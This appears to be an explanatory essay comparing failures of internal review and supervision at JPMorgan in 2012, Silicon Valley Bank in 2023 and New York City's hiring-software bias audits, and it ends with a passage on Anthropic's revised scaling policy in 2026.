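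Outcome testing came too late. A bank can learn little from a short backtest in a calm period about a portfolio that is about to triple in size. JPMorgan Chase also seems not to have focused its effort where harm could be greatest. It conceded that scrutiny had not kept pace with the portfolio's growing complexity, and its reliance on a single inexperienced developer for the main risk figure of a portfolio this size is hard to reconcile with any sensible ranking of models by risk.

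The review fails on all four questions, or very nearly. But that does not prove that a stricter review would have prevented the loss. The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and the usual response was to raise the limit or carry on. If the reviewers had rejected the model, Dimon might have extended the temporary limit, and the traders might have kept buying. But a rejection would at least have forced someone senior to approve the higher risk openly, which no one had to do once the new model was in place.

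### Competence, independence or authority

The reviewers' limited expertise was part of the problem. They analysed the test results poorly, and the task force thought that some of the office's own risk staff lacked the skills their jobs required. But the reviewers' most important failures did not come from a lack of expertise. They understood that manual spreadsheets were dangerous and wrote it down. Comparing the new model with the old one required only setting the two results side by side, and the office was openly promising a large drop. More training would have improved the report, but it's unclear that a better report would have changed the decision.

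The Model Review Group was formally independent. It did not report to the traders, and JPMorgan Chase called it independent in July 2012. The staff who monitored risk inside the office were in a weaker position. The task force found that at least some of them did not consider themselves sufficiently independent of the business, and did not feel able to ask hard questions, criticise the trading strategy or take their concerns to the bank's central risk department. The office's risk committee rarely met, and its regular members all came from within the office. The chief risk officer there was new and learning the job while the traders built the positions.

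The failure to challenge the office extended beyond the hurried model approval to the group that checked the traders' prices. Such checks matter because traders who can set the value of their own positions can hide a loss. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, concluded in 2013 that the group was unequipped for the job and ineffective. The SEC also stressed that such a group must be independent of the traders whose prices it tests.

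A lack of authority is the best-supported explanation, if authority means more than the formal right to say no. The Model Review Group apparently had that right, and neither report describes anyone overruling it. But it lacked the standing to delay an approval that the business was waiting for, or to enforce its own conditions afterwards, which is the influence that the 2011 guidance asked for. JPMorgan's reviewers had much of the competence and the right position in the organization, but their main recommendation had no effect on the office.

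Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012) also supports this reading. Steve Allen, who ran risk methodology at JPMorgan until 2004, said a change with such a large effect would have needed agreement at the most senior level of risk management. A person close to the bank said top risk executives had approved it. At about the same time, half a dozen managers who usually took part in such decisions moved to new jobs. If senior people were ready to accept the model and the colleagues most likely to question it were leaving, a middle-ranking reviewer would have needed unusual confidence to delay its approval.

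The record leaves open the possibility that the reviewers shared the traders' belief that the old model was too cautious, and approved the new one because they thought it was better. If so, more authority would not have helped, because they would still have approved the model. The evidence of pressure makes this less likely to be the full explanation, and a shared belief would not explain why the action plan went unenforced. The inside risk staff's admission that they felt unable to object is stronger evidence of weak standing than anything known about the Model Review Group, because it concerns what people believed they could do.

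### What the bank and its supervisors changed

JPMorgan replaced the office's leaders, added people from outside the office to its risk committee and set more detailed limits. The board halved Dimon's pay. In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC ordered the bank to correct its controls, and the OCC listed the development and implementation of models among the failings. JPMorgan told investors that many of the required steps matched its task force's recommendations and that some were already complete. According to Dolfing, the bank had agreed by October to pay $1.02 billion in penalties, including $300 million to the OCC.

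JPMorgan kept changing the model. In April 2013 the bank said it had adopted another formula for the portfolio, at least the fourth since January 2012, according to *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a press report reposted by the advocacy group Better Markets. The bank's stated aim was consistency with similar products in its corporate and investment bank. That aim is reasonable, and consistency makes it harder for a single office to design its own measure. But frequent changes also make it hard to compare risk between quarters or to collect enough data on any one model to test it properly.

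The OCC also had failures to correct. The subcommittee found that its examiners did not ask about the January breaches or the sudden fall in value-at-risk, though both appeared in routine reports they received. The OCC had an earlier opportunity in December 2010, when it issued a matter requiring attention because the office had not properly documented its investment policies and decisions. The head of the office objected strongly, and the OCC did not make sure that the bank fixed the problem. That finding, which a critic of box-ticking would have seen as a typical complaint about paperwork, concerned a portfolio whose purpose the bank later struggled to explain. JPMorgan called it a hedge but could not produce records showing what it was hedging.

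## Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 and the dispute over process in supervision

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. When it failed on 10 March 2023, its examiners had 31 formal findings open against it, many of them about the kind of process issues that bankers complain about. Some people conclude that the examiners were looking at the wrong things, while others think they saw enough but did not insist that the bank fix its problems. US supervisors have since rewritten their rules because they believe attention to process was a large part of the problem, so it matters how well the record supports that view.

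Much of that record comes from a review that Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, oversaw and released in April 2023. The review draws on examiners' letters and internal bank papers that are normally confidential.

### Bonds that lose value and depositors who can leave

The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when venture capital was plentiful and its customers had more cash than they could spend. It put most of the new deposits into long-dated bonds. These carried little risk of default, but existing bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because buyers can get a better return on new ones. A bond that pays $1.50 a year for ten years and then repays $100 is worth about $80 once new bonds yield 4 percent. A bank that keeps the bond for the full ten years still gets its $100, but it may have to sell at $80 if depositors want their money back sooner.

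About 94 percent of the deposits were above the government insurance limit, according to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, so depositors had good reason to hurry. They were a fairly small network of start-ups and funds. On 8 March the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of roughly 85 percent of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the Barr review. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008, which was considered fast at the time.

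### How a new assumption brought the bank back within its limit

Silicon Valley Bank had a measure that showed the danger, called economic value of equity. This is the present value of everything a bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. Managers calculate how far it would fall if interest rates rose by, for example, one percentage point, and compare the result with a limit. The bank had exceeded its limits on and off since 2017. Its board had set its risk appetite using only interest income over the next year, which looked healthy. The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but Barr's team found no evidence that the full board knew about them.

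To calculate economic value, a bank has to assume how long its deposits will stay, since a current account has no end date. Deposits that stay for years at low interest become more valuable to the bank when market rates rise, which offsets part of the loss on its bonds. Assuming a longer stay therefore reduces the measured risk.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A bank owns $100 billion of bonds and owes $90 billion to depositors, so its equity is $10 billion. Its limit allows a fall of 20 percent in economic value if rates rise by one point. The bonds have a duration of four years, which means that they lose about 4 percent of their value for each one-point rise. The deposits have a duration too, but the bank has to estimate it:

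fall in economic value ≈ 1% × (bond duration × bonds − deposit duration × deposits)

| Assumed duration of deposits | Loss on bonds | Offset from deposits | Fall in economic value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $4.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $3.1 billion (31 percent) | Over the limit |
| 3 years | $4.0 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.3 billion (13 percent) | Within the limit |
| None, because depositors leave at once | $4.0 billion | $0 | $4.0 billion (40 percent) | Over the limit |

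The bank moves from the first row to the second by changing one number. It still owns the same bonds, and its depositors can withdraw their money as freely as before.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022, in response to its breaches. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another chapter of the Barr review, managers relied on a consultant's study of deposits and some of their own analysis. Barr's team thought the change was poorly supported because much of the money had arrived too recently to have a history, the customers were unusual, and depositors tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. Between March and July, managers also removed hedges that protected the bank against rising rates, because they were more worried about rates falling. Rates kept rising, customers moved cash into accounts that paid interest,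 and the bank was soon over its limit again despite the new assumption.

As at JPMorgan in 2012, managers at Silicon Valley Bank who faced a breach changed the measurement instead of the position. JPMorgan's new figure depended partly on an arithmetic mistake, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's rested on an assumption about depositors that a reasonable person might have defended. The bank could have settled the question by comparing that assumption with what depositors actually did, but it did no backtesting of its interest rate models. Its financial risk group acted more as a partner to the business than as a critic of it. Internal auditors had reported wrong data and weak governance in these models since December 2020, but they lacked the standing to get the problems fixed.

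Managers did something similar with the bank's liquidity stress test, which estimates how much cash it would need if many depositors left within 30 days. At the end of August 2022 the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion. In October they revised two sets of assumptions, which cut the estimated need by about $13 billion. Barr's team could not establish why they made the changes. The examiners knew about the revisions and planned to look at them in 2023.

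### What the 31 findings were about

The 31 findings, about three times the number at comparable banks, were all matters requiring attention or the more urgent "matters requiring immediate attention". The Federal Reserve lists every one by date, and sorting them by subject gives this picture:

| Subject | Open findings |
|---|---|
| Technology, data and information security | 13 |
| Liquidity | 6 |
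| Board, internal audit and the risk-management programme | 3 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 |
| Outside vendors | 2 |
| Money laundering and sanctions controls | 2 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 |
| Trust services | 1 |

Examiners issued their single formal finding on interest rate risk in November 2022, four months before the bank failed. They had noticed the limit breaches in three successive annual examinations, but they raised their concerns about interest rate risk only in written advisories or spoken remarks, which did not oblige the bank to act. They issued the formal finding after the bank's interest income had fallen, although its model had predicted a rise.

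Escalation was slow even where examiners had made formal findings. In 2021 the bank passed $100 billion in assets, and a larger team of examiners took over. That November the new team issued six findings on liquidity and considered lowering the bank's rating for governance. But the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier, and officials decided they did not yet have enough evidence to change that rating. In May 2022 the examiners told the bank that its board oversight, risk-management programme and internal audit were inadequate. They lowered its ratings in August, for the first time since at least 2017. Officials then worked for more than seven months on a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, which was still a draft when the bank failed.

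According to the Federal Reserve, the bank's directors often treated findings as "a compliance exercise". In response to them, the directors replaced the chief risk officer, hired staff and commissioned an assessment of gaps, but they did not change how the bank invested its deposits.

Each year, staff at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington rate the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision. For 2022, they gave the San Francisco Reserve Bank's programme for supervising large banks their top rating, "Strong", and praised the team that supervised Silicon Valley Bank.

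### Too little force or the wrong targets?

Barr's team concluded that supervisors did not fully appreciate some of the bank's weaknesses and did not do enough to make the bank fix the problems they did see. In November 2021, for example, supervisors found that the bank's liquidity stress test relied on unsuitable assumptions about deposits and that the bank had not properly tested its emergency sources of cash. Sixteen months later, depositors ran and the bank could not raise cash quickly enough. The central bank's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) also noted that examiners had identified weaknesses but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022.

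Stronger enforcement would have done less about interest rate risk, because for years examiners had made no formal demand about it to enforce and had rated the bank satisfactory on it throughout. Promptly fixing everything on the examiners' list as of October 2022 would have improved the bank's passwords, vendor contracts and plan for emergency borrowing, but it would not have changed which bonds the bank owned.

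Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, puts more weight on what supervisors focused on. The OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) makes the same argument, citing the 2023 failures as a reason to focus supervisors' resources on material financial risks. The list of findings gives this view some support, since 13 were about technology and one was about interest rates. The examiners' schedule also supports it. The new team discussed a full examination of interest rate risk for 2022 but postponed it to the third quarter of 2023 so that examinations of governance and liquidity could come first, and the bank failed before it took place.

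The examiners' handling of liquidity also counts in Bowman's favour, because attention to process seems to have made it easier to overlook the bank's actual cash position. They criticised the bank's liquidity practices but continued to describe its cash position as sufficient, even after the bank's own stress test showed a 30-day shortfall. Both the examiners and the bank called the shortfall "operational". Barr's team thought that it apparently broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding.

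A count of findings is a poor measure of attention, since a technology problem can stay open for years without taking up much of an examiner's time. The examiners were also short of time. The hours scheduled for the bank fell by over 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, while it was growing rapidly. In some of the annual examinations, one person covered interest rates, investments, liquidity and model risk management within two or three weeks. Dropping every question about passwords would not have freed enough time for a thorough review. The Federal Reserve also had information about the bank's risks. According to its *Additional Topics*, an internal report noted the breach of the economic value limit in late 2021, and another in June 2022 put the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital.

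Bowman commissioned a second review from the consulting firm Starling. She called the case "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" in a Fox Business Network interview (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). On 18 September she announced the first results (Bowman, 2026, *initial findings from independent review of Silicon Valley Bank*). The review found that supervisors knew or should have known about the main vulnerabilities by March 2022 and did not act decisively. Starling attributed the delay partly to unclear authority and partly to a culture in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain (NBC Palm Springs, 2026, *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse*). These findings are much closer to Barr's account than one would expect from the political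 argument.

The two reviews disagree mainly about why supervisors were timid. Barr's team blamed, among other things, a shift in policy under Randal Quarles, who was vice chair for supervision until October 2021. Staff told the team in interviews that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, though no formal policy required it. Starling found that neither the regulatory changes of 2018 nor any directive from Quarles caused the delays. Staff can feel pressure without receiving a directive, so the accounts are compatible on that point. The 2018 change of threshold is harder to dismiss. The Federal Reserve raised the size at which a bank moved to closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which Barr's team calculated had postponed that step for Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years.

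Both reviews raise concerns about conflicts of interest. Barr's team consisted of Federal Reserve staff judging their own institution. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness with ties to the Bank Policy Institute called the material the team released "selective and incomplete". In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators objected that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Quarles. The Federal Reserve released Starling's findings without the full report, and Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, describes the preliminary version as mostly an assessment of three earlier government reviews. Starling's agreement with Barr that supervisors acted too slowly is therefore not really independent confirmation.

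### The reading that became policy

Bowman's priorities reached examiners before Starling had begun. In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo the Federal Reserve released in November 2025, Aiken and Williams (2025) told staff to put material financial risks ahead of paperwork. They did not specify how serious a fault had to be before an examiner could issue a formal finding. Guynn and Williams set that threshold in April 2026, the same month as SR 26-2. A finding based on safety and soundness now requires a "significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's financial condition, unless the harm has already happened. Staff must estimate the probability and severity in good faith, with enough evidence to make the estimate plausible.

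The OCC and FDIC went further and wrote their standard into a regulation, finalised on 27 August 2026 and effective from 2 November. An examiner can issue a matter requiring attention if a practice departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and could reasonably be expected, under current or foreseeable conditions, to materially harm the bank's finances or put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. An examiner can also issue one if the practice has already caused such harm, or for a substantive violation of banking law. To call a practice "unsafe or unsound", which can lead to formal enforcement, the agencies must show that harm is likely. Examiners can still raise lesser faults as observations, which the bank may ignore.

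The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, so the April principles are the ones to test against its case. One provision would have helped because it counts harm as significant if the estimated loss would leave a bank less than well capitalised with its assets valued at market prices. Starling found that Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses exceeded its capital, so this test would have given examiners a clear basis for a finding without requiring them to predict a run.

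Other provisions would have made it harder for examiners to act. In August 2022 they lowered the bank's overall rating even though only one of its six components, management, had become unsatisfactory. Under the current principles, examiners are not to give management more weight than the other components, so that downgrade, the first formal warning, would be difficult to justify today. In early 2023 supervisors comparing liquidity practices across several large banks provisionally concluded that Silicon Valley Bank's stress test deserved an urgent finding. Such comparisons now need special approval. Concerns that fall short of the new threshold become observations, the same kind of non-binding remark that examiners had made, without result, about the bank's interest rate problems.

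It is also doubtful whether the principles will make timid examiners bolder. It should help that they ask examiners only for a plausible estimate, not certainty. The Federal Reserve has also introduced monthly reports that take unresolved concerns directly to senior supervisors, which might have shortened those seven months of drafting. But the principles encourage banks to report examiners who depart from them, and nobody has a similar reason to report an examiner who stays silent. Examiners who already think it safer to do nothing could easily see this as another reason not to act.

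### Process faults as early warnings

In several of the 36 comments on the OCC and FDIC's proposal, commenters objected that weak policies and procedures often show up before losses do, and that by the time financial harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent it. Some also worried that banks would improve their financial results at the expense of their controls.

In the preamble to the rule, the agencies replied that commenters had asserted this link without demonstrating it, and that it did not match the agencies' own experience. They added that a fault in procedure can still support a finding if it meets the financial test. They answered the complaint about lateness by saying that a matter requiring attention needs a lower probability of harm than an unsafe practice does. They gave Silicon Valley Bank as an example, arguing that a large rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable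 throughout 2022, so the bank's exposure to one could have justified a finding under the new standard.

That is true, but examiners could also have issued a formal finding under the old standard about limits that the bank had been breaching since 2017. They did not, so it is only modestly reassuring that the new standard would have permitted one. The agencies also offered no more data for their view than the commenters did for theirs.

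The case supports the commenters on the narrower question of whether process faults can appear before financial ones. In August 2022 examiners still rated the bank's capital, earnings and exposure to interest rates as satisfactory, but rated its management and governance as unsatisfactory. The bank already stood out from its peers for its number of open findings, most of them about process. But it is only one bank, chosen because it failed. Other banks may have long lists of similar faults and still be sound, in which case the warning would mostly be a false alarm. Supervisors could check by comparing past findings at banks that failed with those at similar banks that survived, since they hold the confidential records for both.

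The division between process and financial risk may be part of the difficulty. Failing to backtest a deposit model is a process fault, and it causes no loss on the day an examiner notices it. But it left Silicon Valley Bank with no good way of knowing whether its depositors would stay, and the bank's measured risk depended on that. A poor inventory of computer equipment is also a process fault, but it doesn't affect what a bank knows about its depositors. The OCC and FDIC allow examiners to consider several faults together, so an examiner at one of their banks could combine missing backtests with repeated limit breaches and meet the financial test. The examiner would have to make that argument while the bank was still reporting good profits, as Silicon Valley Bank was when its examiners decided in late 2021 that they needed more evidence.

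## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some of their hiring software audited for bias every year. The city adopted the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms. Unlike bank examiners, the city does not know which organizations it supervises and cannot ask each one for a list of the models it uses. Researchers and state auditors have since measured the law's results.

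The law covers tools that rank CVs or score applicants, not frontier models. Bias in hiring is also easier to measure than most of the harms that worry frontier developers, because a large employer can count who got through, while a developer hopes never to have a serious cyberattack to count. And the law applies to many employers, whereas so few companies build frontier models that one could not easily skip an audit unnoticed. New York's experience is therefore little help in judging whether auditors can assess a dangerous capability. It is more useful as evidence of what companies do when they decide whether a law covers them, pay their own auditor and have to publish the result, which matters for audit duties on frontier developers too.

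### What the audit computes

An audit compares how often a tool favours people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. In its final rule, DCWP (2023) told auditors to work out each group's selection rate and divide it by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants for an interview. The selection rates are 0.45 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.45, or 0.67. Auditors repeat the calculation for combinations of sex and race.

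If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large differences among the top scorers. A tool could put equal shares of men and women above the median even if the top 5 percent were mostly men, and the employer may interview only that 5 percent.

US federal agencies have traditionally followed the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though not as proof of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains that the law does not require any specific action based on the audit results, although other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer can therefore publish a ratio of 0.67 two years in a row, keep using the tool and still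 comply with Local Law 144.

The law relies on publicity. Job seekers are supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with unfair tools, which should give employers and software vendors a reason to make the tools fairer.

### Who decides whether the law applies

Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's law requires an audit of their hiring software. They need one only if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor or use it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, points out that a company falls outside the law as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision. Avoiding an audit this way is lawful, and it may even improve hiring if the managers weigh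 each application. But an outsider can't tell whether they do that or just accept the tool's ranking.

An employer that accepts that it needs an audit chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP does not approve auditors, but it excludes anyone who helped develop or use the tool, or who has a material financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit fee can hardly count as such an interest, so the auditor still depends on a client that would prefer a good result. Bank validators also work for the company whose models they check, but examiners may read their reports.

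The auditor also has a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city did not specify how auditors should access the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it. An auditor who thinks there is too little real data may use test data, and DCWP's only requirement for test data is that the published summary explain where they came from.

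### Why a missing audit is not proof of a violation

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about their use of hiring software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, and because the students did not apply for jobs, they could not see notices that employers sent by email.

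These numbers do not establish widespread disobedience. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may use one but have concluded that the law does not apply. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit where nobody can find it. It may also have an audit and have decided to keep it private. Only some of these are violations, and outsiders cannot tell which cases are which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They can count the employers that published something, but not the share that broke the law, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

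The researchers also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but kept them out of its hiring for New York jobs to comply. The law changed how that company hired, although no audit had found anything wrong.

Some evidence suggests that employers hide bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have an incentive to do this, because a violation costs at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while a published low ratio could help someone win a discrimination case for a larger sum. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, as we would expect if employers published mainly good results. Fair tools would produce the same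 pattern, but auditors in the interviews thought that many tools on the market fall below 0.8.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8.

The 53 percent figure counts audits with at least one low ratio, while the nine out of 386 are individual ratios, so the two findings need not conflict. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and all their combinations has 23 ratios. With that many comparisons, a small group's ratio can easily fall below 0.8 by chance, even if the tool is fair. Still, employers evidently do publish some unflattering numbers, so concealment can't fully explain the good ones.

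Many of the ratios are also much less certain than they look. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could matter by assuming that all the missing people belonged to one group. If x applicants are missing, that group's true selection rate lies between two extremes:

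selected / (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applicants + x)

In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants, all women, did not state their sex. If the tool rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 30 / 150, or 0.20. If it selected all 50, the rate would be 80 / 150, or 0.53. With the men's rate still at 0.45, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.19, compared with the published 0.67. On this assumption, which the researchers accept is extreme, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in audits that disclosed the number of missing applicants. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure would fall to 28 percent.

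About a sixth of the reports used test data, and in some of those audits a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores don't differ systematically between groups, so these audits will tend to make even a badly biased tool look fair. In audits based on real applicants, employers may pool their data with data from other companies that use the same tool, and readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that posted the audit.

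### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had found one problem when it reviewed the audits of 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. DCWP's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

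Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published an audit, so the comparison measures how carefully the city read those audits, not how many employers had none. The 17 problems are potential violations that nobody has fully investigated, and one company may account for several. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found, so stricter enforcement would probably benefit its business.

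The city relied mostly on complaints to find employers that had not done an audit. When the State Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of the calls never reached DCWP. Applicants also can't easily complain about a tool if they don't know it has scored them. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the city no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the city had this power and rarely used it.

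DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The point about resources may well be fair, but the lack of evidence is not reassuring, because the agency waited for complaints while most of the test calls were misrouted.

### Ritual and avoidance

An employer that publishes an audit but would have used the hiring tool in the same way without it has performed a compliance ritual. An employer that uses a hiring tool and has no audit has avoided the review altogether, either lawfully by giving managers the main say or unlawfully by ignoring the rule. New York has both problems, whereas JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank did carry out reviews, and the trouble was what happened to the findings.

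The remedies for ritual and avoidance can work against each other. If the city banned tools with an impact ratio below 0.8, a bad audit would have consequences, but more employers would claim that their managers play the predominant role in hiring decisions to avoid the law. Extending the law to every hiring tool without setting a minimum ratio would produce many more audits that nobody has to act on.

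There is little evidence that the published audits could have come out negative. An auditor can report a low ratio, but no ratio counts as a failure under the law. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" its own standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and they found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

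It is harder to establish whether anyone acted on a bad result. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas and did not answer when Wright and colleagues asked about it. It may have stopped using the tool, or it may only have removed the audit. Vendors may also repair their software after a private audit, much as a bank's developers may fix a model before the validators write their report. No study has measured this, so the evidence does not show that the audits change nothing.

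The law does better on outcome testing than expected. Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants, so they compared how the tool's actual results differed between groups. Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, never backtested its interest rate models. But it is difficult to check whether a tool has improved. Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the new audits appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones. Some employers or auditors also posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier results.

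The law and its enforcement also did not focus effort where harm could be greatest. The law requires the same calculation for a tool that screens 50 people as for one that screens 500,000, and it does not require testing for age or disability bias. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection spent its reviewing time on 32 companies that had already come forward.

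Avoidance is probably the larger problem, though its size is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, while an industry report found that more than 98 percent use software to track applicants. The law may not cover much of that software, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

### What the city has changed since

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, get technical help and ask for demonstrations of the tools. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why so few people complain or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had found. These commitments should make it harder to publish a careless audit, but they do much less about employers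 that publish no audit at all.

The city's attitude may have changed since then. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools and reports that the agency has more money, more staff and a new research division. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But many of the agency's recent initiatives concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

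Applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144. Ballard Spahr's *New York City's Proposed POWER Act* (2026) describes a pending city bill that would let people sue businesses over "unlawful" practices but does not define "unlawful." If courts read the term to cover a missing bias audit, applicants would no longer have to wait for the city to act, but they would still need to find out that an employer had used hiring software.

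The audit seems unchanged since 2023, with no minimum impact ratio. The larger change has come from New York State, which amended its Human Rights Law in December 2025 to recognise expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* contrasts this with President Trump's order that federal agencies give such cases low priority. A low impact ratio could now be more useful to someone suing in New York, which gives employers more reason to fix a biased tool but also more reason not to publish the audit.

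## Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks under pressure in 2026

Employers in New York could often avoid a bias audit by deciding that the law did not cover their software. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have even more freedom. Each company wrote its own safety framework, itself decides whether a model has reached one of the framework's danger levels, and can rewrite the framework, although some laws now require large developers to publish one. Such promises are easy to keep until they would delay a model, and in 2026 both companies reached that point. Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise, while OpenAI halted work several times, only partly because of its framework.

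### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), the sets of safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of model capability. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy therefore specified in advance what would count as failure and what would follow. JPMorgan's reviewers had nothing comparable in 2012, when they approved a model despite recording a serious fault in it.

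The policy had some effect. MarketNews, which summarises Anthropic's announcement of the new version, reports that the company activated its third set of safeguards in May 2025 and credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But a company gives up less by activating safeguards that are ready than by stopping work because they are not.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry, separate from what Anthropic commits to do alone, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. It also introduces a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for safety work, and risk reports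 every three to six months, with provision for outside review.

MarketNews gives three reasons for the change: the capability thresholds were blurrier than Anthropic expected, regulation was moving slowly, and a single company could hardly meet the requirements of the highest safety levels. The last reason is the most serious, but it doesn't justify the change by itself, because the original policy already required Anthropic to pause if it could not build the safeguards. To justify dropping that requirement, Anthropic also has to argue that a pause by one company would do little good, presumably because its rivals would carry on. The blurry thresholds are a weaker reason, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could treat it as if it were.

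In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He expects the new policy to have some influence on the company but thinks its basic design principle is flexibility. He and Anthropic could both be right, because people can rely on an unwise promise. The lasting damage is probably to the credibility of future commitments, since readers of the roadmap now know that Anthropic may withdraw a commitment once it looks too burdensome, which is when outsiders most need it.

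### Where the comparison with a bank's limit fails

Managers at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank changed a limit or a measurement just as it began to restrain them, and they had respectable reasons. Anthropic also had respectable reasons for changing its rule, which it did when it could see that the higher levels would be very hard to reach. An outsider struggles to tell a good reason from a convenient one because the company would give the same explanation either way.

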